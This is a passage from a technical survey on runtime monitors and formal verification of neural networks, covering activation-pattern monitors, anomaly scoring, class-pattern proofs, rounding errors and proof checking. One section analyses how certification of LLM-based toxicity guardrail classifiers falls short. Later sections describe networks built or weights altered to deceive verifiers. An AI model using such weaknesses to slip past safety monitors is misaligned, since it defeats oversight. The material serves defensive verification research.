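A laboratory race track exposed a practical problem with these monitors. The network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle, and tiny changes, such as in the daylight, could set off alarms although nothing unusual had happened. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) addresses this by storing more than the exact values of each training input. For every training input, the method

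1. computes bounds on each neuron's value over all inputs within a distance Δ,
2. marks the neuron on or off if the bounds allow only that state, and "either" if they allow both,
3. adds all the patterns that these marks allow to the stored set.

An input within Δ of a training input then cannot trigger an alarm. The same method works for boxes, which must enclose the bounds instead of the single values.

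Loose bounds can make the monitor accept more than it needs to. For the training input (1, 0) on the four-neuron network, with Δ = 0.25, box bounds are too loose to show that c stays on in this ball, so the method marks c as "either" and stores the pattern (on, on, either, off). This pattern covers the states at (2, 1), where the scores tie, but linear bounds would have given a pattern that excludes them.

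On the track, the change cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan give as a realistic rate for automated driving, this would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

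### Scoring instead of accepting or rejecting

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, combine on/off patterns with boxes and give each input a score. Their method works as follows:

1. Group the training inputs of a class by the similarity of their on/off patterns. For convolutional networks, compare the share of image positions at which each channel (a feature detector applied across the image) is on.
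2. Draw a box around the numeric values of each group, using several layers.
3. For a live input, count the values that lie outside each box of the predicted class, and take the smallest count as the score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Grouping inputs with similar patterns tends to produce boxes that cover fewer separate pieces of the input space and less empty space. A box whose range includes zero at n neurons can correspond to as many as 2ⁿ pieces, and n is small when the inputs disagree at few neurons.

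On the four-neuron network, let (1, −1) and (1, 0) form one group for class 1. Across this group, the sums before ReLU range from 1 to 2 for a, 0 to 1 for b, 0.3 to 1 for c and −1 to −0.4 for d. At (5, −5) the sums are 10, 0, 5 and −5. Three of them lie outside the box, so the score is 3 out of 4, although "c on" proves that this input gets class 1. A high score means that an input is far from the training data, not that it is misclassified.

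A second version of the score averages over all classes, weighting each by the probability the network gives it. The table shows this version's false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, next to the lowest rate the paper lists for an existing method. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images include house numbers and textures, and the similar ones come from other collections of everyday objects.

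| Known images | Unrelated: new score | Unrelated: best existing | Similar: new score | Similar: best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 50.7% | 58.2% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.5% | 27.2% | 58.4% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22.4% | 16.5% | 66.2% | 59.8% |

The method does well against competing methods, but these rates are far too high for a system that has to stop at every alarm. A user can raise the threshold to lower them, but the method will then miss more unfamiliar images.

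Grouping by activation pattern contributed little to the result. When Yahiaoui and colleagues instead grouped the images by their values in the layer before the scores, detection was almost the same on CIFAR-10 and slightly better for similar images on CIFAR-100. Averaging over classes mattered more. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, it reduced false alarms on unrelated images from 34.8% to 22.4%.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

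Prophecy's rules for right and wrong predictions can also be used to monitor a classifier on live inputs. Gopinath and colleagues train one decision tree on each chosen layer, and each tree votes on whether the classifier's prediction is "correct" or "incorrect". The majority decides, and a tie, which is possible only with an even number of votes, gives the verdict "uncertain".

An accurate network makes few mistakes, so there are few examples for learning rules that detect them. One published rule for misclassified MNIST digits is based on 54 training images. Of the held-out images that satisfied the rule, 80% were misclassified, but the rule found only 30% of all errors.

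Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools for predicting errors in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. One, SelfChecker, estimates at each layer which class an input most resembles, and raises an alarm if most layers disagree with the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10 it caught 1,251 of 1,955 errors (64%), with false alarms on 239 of 8,045 correct predictions (3%). The other, DeepInfer, derives conditions on the input itself and generally performed best. Only Prophecy handled both images and tabular data without modification. Pinconschi and colleagues scored "uncertain" as "incorrect", so each tie on a correct prediction counted as a false alarm.

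*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* draws one set of boxes around the values from correct predictions and another around those from wrong predictions. It uses "uncertain" in a different sense, for an input that falls in both sets. In the two-neuron example with four correct and two wrong predictions, an input with the values (0.3, 0.3) is uncertain if a single box encloses all four correct ones. Splitting those four into two clusters, each with its own box, leaves the input only in the box for wrong predictions, so the monitor rejects it. If smaller boxes do not remove such an overlap, the network itself probably fails to separate correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones.

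### Alarms and silence without a class guarantee

If a monitor stores every pattern from the correctly classified training images, an alarm proves that none of those images produced the live input's pattern, but not that the prediction is wrong. In the MNIST test at distance 0, 684 of the 766 alarms were for images that the network had classified correctly.

We can conclude less when the monitor gives no warning. The recorded neurons behaved much as they did in training, but Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar object can produce such values too. The network may also assign a different class to another input with the same recorded states. For example, on the four-neuron network, a monitor that reads only a and b records "on, on" for both (1, 0), which the network puts in class 1, and (4, 3), which it puts in class 2.

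Every other property of such a monitor is a measured rate that depends on the test. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan complain that the field has no rigorous way to design and validate monitors. They give their own demonstration as a bad example because clothing was its only kind of unfamiliar input. Good results on clothing are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on letters, or on digits photographed in poor light.

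### Inputs that match another class

Some monitors, including those of Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues, check an input only against the stored set for the predicted class. They accept an input in that set even if it also lies in another class's set. Checking all the sets reveals the conflict and takes little extra time for ten classes.

| Stored sets that contain the input | Reasonable response |
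|---|---|
| Predicted class only | Accept |
| Predicted class and another | Flag as uncertain |
| Another class only | Reject, and report the other class |
| None | Reject as unfamiliar |

If an input matches only the patterns of a class other than the predicted one, the monitor should not automatically switch to that class, because matching stored data does not prove that the class is correct. SelfChecker offers its alternative class as advice.

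If every class pattern has an unrestricted class guarantee, the cases in the two middle rows cannot occur. A conflict would point to a fault in the proof or in the software running the network.

Widening the stored sets makes conflicts more likely. Suppose a monitor reads all four neurons of the small network and has stored these patterns:

| Class | Training input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
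| 1 | (1, −1) | on | off | on | off |
| 1 | (1, 0) | on | on | on | off |
| 2 | (1, 1) | off | on | off | on |
| 2 | (1, 0.9) | on | on | off | on |

The input (2, 1) produces the pattern (on, on, off, off), which is in neither set. When the sets are widened by a distance of 1, both include it, because it differs from the second pattern only at c and from the fourth only at d. In general, sets widened by a distance γ share a pattern exactly when two stored patterns of different classes differ at 2γ neurons or fewer. The pattern (on, on, on, on) is also in both widened sets, but this doesn't matter because no input produces it.

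Cheng and colleagues choose the distance using labelled validation images, increasing it until an alarm is likely to coincide with an error. This doesn't preserve a class guarantee. For example, the pattern "a on, b off" guarantees class 1, but a monitor that tolerates one mismatch also accepts "a on, b on", which includes (4, 3) from class 2. A monitor that relies on a proof can instead use a pattern loosened by Coarsen, which keeps the guarantee. For the digit 0, this would cut alarms on test images from 28.5% to 1.2%.

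## What a proof about a pattern does and does not guarantee

In full, a class guarantee for class i has this form:

for the network with these exact weights, computed in exact arithmetic, every input in the set X that follows the pattern of i gets class i.

The proof applies only to the exact weights it was done for, so retraining the network or storing its weights in a more compact number format ends the guarantee until someone repeats the proof. In the four-neuron network, for example, the pattern "c on" forces class 1 because c and d are never on together, but changing one weight can break this. Suppose d becomes max(0, −0.5a + 0.3b), with 0.3 in place of 0.1. At the input (8, 3), a is 5 and b is 11, so c is 0.3 and d is 0.8. The input still follows "c on", but the network now assigns it to class 2.

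### The network's answer and the right answer

The proof guarantees which class the network returns, but that class may differ from what the image shows. If a mislabelled, unclear or deliberately altered image follows a proved pattern for class i, the network will always give it class i, even if that is wrong.

A possible example is the test image labelled 7 in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Its caption states that the image follows the proved pattern for 1, but the published counts contradict this. If the caption is right, the network must answer 1. Geng and colleagues consider the label wrong. They may be right, but the proof is not evidence for that, because it would also hold if the writer had meant a 7 and drawn the top stroke too short.

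Whether the guarantee helps against an altered image depends on the image's original class. If the network misreads an altered 1, the image must have left the pattern region for 1. But an attacker can also try to push a 7 into that region, where the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1. The adversarial tests on VGG-19 checked only whether altered images still followed the pattern of their original class, so they don't show how hard it is to enter another class's region.

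### A specification taken from the network itself

The specification for ordinary software normally comes from outside the program. A sorting program, for example, has to meet a definition of "sorted" that doesn't depend on how the program works. A class pattern, however, comes from the same network it is used to verify. Geng and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they consider writing a specification for images by hand no easier than programming the classifier. The objection is that the reasoning is circular, because if a network has learned a class incorrectly, its pattern will contain the same mistake and the proof can still succeed.

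Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them. The activation pattern shared by photographs of ships would then include some neurons that respond to water. A verifier might prove that the network classifies every image following this pattern as "ship", even though some of those images show only empty sea.

A specification taken from the network can still fail. Marabou found counterexamples to the MNIST pattern for 9 and to seven of the ten CIFAR-10 patterns at δ = 0.99. A successful proof therefore shows that the network treats a whole region consistently, but not whether that region matches the real class. Researchers test the match by counting how many held-out images follow the pattern and comparing their labels. Because people supplied those labels, this test uses information from outside the network. At δ = 0.99, no test images of other digits followed the pattern for 1.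 Geng and colleagues call that pattern, "to some extent", a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST.

The test can only detect mistakes that show up in the held-out images. If nearly all the ships in the test set are on water, and few other images show water, a ship pattern that responds to water instead of ships will still have high coverage and precision. Exposing the mistake would require photographs of ships in dry dock and of empty sea. The test may also miss labeling mistakes shared by the training and test sets. If someone had swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout both sets, every proof and every count could come out just as well. The counts also provide little information about the parts of the pattern region that contain no realistic images. The pattern for 1 is therefore better described as defining the inputs that this network treats like a typical training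 image of a 1.

### Inputs outside every pattern

An input that follows no proved pattern gets no guarantee. Geng and colleagues call these inputs the unspecified region, and they plot it for a small two-input network trained on 20 points. One training point lies so close to the edge of its class's pattern region that a small box around it may contain an adversarial example from the unspecified region.

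The unspecified region can be small. On the four-neuron network, "c on" forces class 1 and "d on" forces class 2, leaving only the inputs whose scores tie. But on MNIST at δ = 0.99, about one in five test images follows no class pattern. The network probably classifies most of these correctly, but the proofs provide no evidence about whether it does.

### Regions of neuron values

A class pattern defines a set of inputs, so a genuine counterexample to its guarantee is an input that someone can run through the network. Some verification methods instead start from a region of neuron values in one layer, such as a box, and check whether any values in it lead to the wrong output. This takes much less computation because the verifier can ignore the earlier layers. But the region may include values that no input produces.

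*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "reachable activation space" for the values that a chosen set of inputs produces. Even the smallest box around these values can contain values that none of those inputs produce. On the four-neuron network, the input (1, −1) gives c = 1 and d = 0, while (1, 1) gives c = 0 and d = 0.2. The smallest box containing both pairs also contains the pair c = 0.1 and d = 0.15, which no input can produce.

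A counterexample made of such values doesn't show whether the network is right on every input. The verifier can avoid this problem by deriving the values from an input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this in a related task, where researchers replace the values of some neurons to isolate what the others contribute. It puts the full network and a copy of the part under study into a single query, each with its own input, and takes the replacement values from the full network. Each replacement value is then one the network can produce from an input, but the verifier can no longer skip the earlier layers.

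### Text-safety classifiers

This problem is worse for text, which has no counterpart to small changes in pixel brightness. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to and from a chatbot for harmful content. They trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect toxic language.

Each classifier turns a message into a long list of numbers h, its last hidden state, and computes a score σ(w·h + b). Here w and b are learned weights, and σ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose a box limits each number hₖ to between lₖ and uₖ. The lowest value of w·h + b in the box is then

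z = b + the sum over k of min(wₖlₖ, wₖuₖ),

because each number can take its worst value independently of the others. If σ(z) is above τ, the classifier flags everything in the box. This takes one pass through the numbers and no search.

Kezins and colleagues built their regions from the hidden states of 10,000 harmful messages. They tried a single box, rotated to fit the data closely, and several smaller boxes around clusters. To measure how well the regions represent harmful messages, they built versions from 9,900 of the messages and tested them on the other 100 and on 100 benign ones. Recall measures how many of the harmful test messages a region covers, and precision measures how well it excludes benign ones.

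| Region | Model | Precision | Recall | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | GPT-2 | 56% | 83% | no |
| One box | Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 23% | no |
| Several boxes | GPT-2 | about 65% | about 61% | no |
| Several boxes | Llama-3.1-8B | about 64% | at most 28% | no |

For BERT, using several boxes kept precision near 100%, but recall was lower than with one box. No box-shaped region could be certified for it.

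These failures could come from boxes that include benign messages or from classifiers that miss harmful ones. The GPT-2 boxes contain many benign messages, which a good classifier should not flag, so the boxes are part of the problem. The counterexamples can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can turn a hidden state back into a message. But Kezins and colleagues also found that some of the harmful messages used to build the regions scored below the threshold, so the classifiers do miss some harmful messages. A single box around all the harmful messages includes these, so it was bound to fail verification. Ordinary testing would have been enough to find these misses.

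The third kind of region is a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of one or more bell-shaped distributions fitted to the hidden states. It fits the data more flexibly than the first two kinds, and one version reached a recall of 97% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its certificate is the probability that a hidden state drawn from the fitted distribution scores above the classifier's threshold. Kezins and colleagues calculated this probability for two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and one low enough to flag all 100 harmful test messages. The table also shows how many benign test messages the classifier flags at each threshold, derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

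| Model | Balanced: certified probability | Balanced: benign flagged | Low: certified probability | Low: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama-3.1-8B. BERT reaches 100% but in doing so flags most benign messages. The 100% figure is also rounded, since a bell-shaped distribution always leaves some probability on the wrong side of the threshold. This kind of certificate applies to a fitted distribution, so unlike a class guarantee, it does not cover every input. All of these results concern only the final scoring step, and no certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 messages.

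### From exact arithmetic to running code

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results at almost every step. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Computed from left to right in that format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

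Rounding can change both a neuron's state and the winning class. At the input (3, 2) on the four-neuron network, a = 1 and b = 5, so the sum for d is −0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0 and the scores tie. But the 64-bit format cannot store 0.1 exactly and uses a slightly larger number. With that stored weight, exact arithmetic makes the sum about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so d is on and class 2 wins. A program that rounds the product before adding gets exactly 0.5 for the product, so the sum is 0, d is off and the scores tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the lowest class number, it returns class 1. A processor that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding only once, can keep the difference and return class 2.

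In this example, a monitor for "d on" would reject the input whenever the program computes d as off. Rounding can also turn on a neuron that is off in exact arithmetic, and a monitor might then accept an input that the proof does not cover.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They tested eight verification methods, including DeepPoly and a version of the technique behind α,β-CROWN, on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. Every method missed the harmful behaviour in at least two networks. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but 0.11% when it handled them one at a time. Szász and colleagues think sound verification is possible if the computing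 environment always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows it exactly.

Ordinary networks are much less exposed to false certificates caused by floating-point execution. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic to bound how fast a network's scores can change. It certifies an input if the winning class leads by more than the scores could change within distance ε. On three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched around the certified test images and found none.

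Murray then deliberately altered the weights of the MNIST network. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates for test images were now false at the usual ε of 0.3. Rounding is therefore a small concern if the network comes from a trusted source, but a serious one if the supplier might want to deceive the verifier.

To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it can move the scores and adds that amount to the lead required of the winning class. A class guarantee requires only a lead above zero, so it would need a further change. For the pattern "c on", class 1 leads by 2c, which can be arbitrarily small. A proof that allows for rounding would have to exclude inputs with a very small c.

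The alternative is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Networks with 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what the tools could handle, and the smaller MNIST network used for class patterns has 1,024 neurons.

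### Checking the verifier

Verifiers, like other programs, contain bugs. Manino and colleagues found that ESBMC, a software verifier they help develop, had a faulty algorithm that nobody noticed until they released an earlier version of their test problems. After that release, the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. In the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, Kaulen and colleagues counted 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one tool, SobolBox.

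The right answer is usually unknown in advance, so the competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Whether a counterexample is valid can depend on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began checking inputs with no tolerance, running the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary may still be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

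Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but to check a proof they need a record of the verifier's steps. For linear constraints, this record can be a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For example, the proof that c and d are never on together adds the conditions for "c on" and "d on" to 0.1 times the condition b ≥ 0, which gives 0 > 0. Anyone with the multipliers 1, 1 and 0.1 can repeat this calculation without trusting the program that found them.

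*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing such records with exact fractions, which avoids rounding in the check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one record grows linearly with the size of the record and the constraints. But each case in a branch-and-bound search needs its own record, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

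One version of Marabou already produces proofs that a separate program can check. A class pattern fixes many neurons in advance, so its proofs may need fewer cases and be shorter than most. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to shorten proofs. The verifier would prove the property for a smaller, simplified network, then prove that this network's possible outputs always include the original's. The method had not been implemented, and the paper notes that most tools still produce no proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) still lists importing such proofs into general proof-checking software as future work. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Checking a proof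 would expose bugs in the verifier, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not rule out rounding errors.

### Judging a published claim

Most verifiers ignore rounding in the deployed network and produce no checkable proof, so published claims rarely differ in these two weaknesses. They differ much more in the following details.

| Detail | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Does the proof cover every valid image? | Prophecy's proofs cover only recorded ranges of values, so a new image can satisfy the rule and still lack a guarantee. |
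| Rival classes | Which other classes did the verifier rule out? | Each successful CIFAR-10 proof for a class pattern rules out one wrong class of nine. |
| Timeouts | Did the verifier answer every query? | A single unanswered query leaves the class guarantee unproved. |
| Layer | Which neurons does the pattern fix? | A pattern close to the output may only restate the network's decision. |
| Ball restriction | Is the proof limited to a ball, and does the reference image follow the pattern? | If no input in the ball follows the pattern, the proof is true but empty. |
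| Coverage per class | How many held-out images of each class follow the proved pattern? | The 84% in the best-known MNIST result applies only to the digit 1. |
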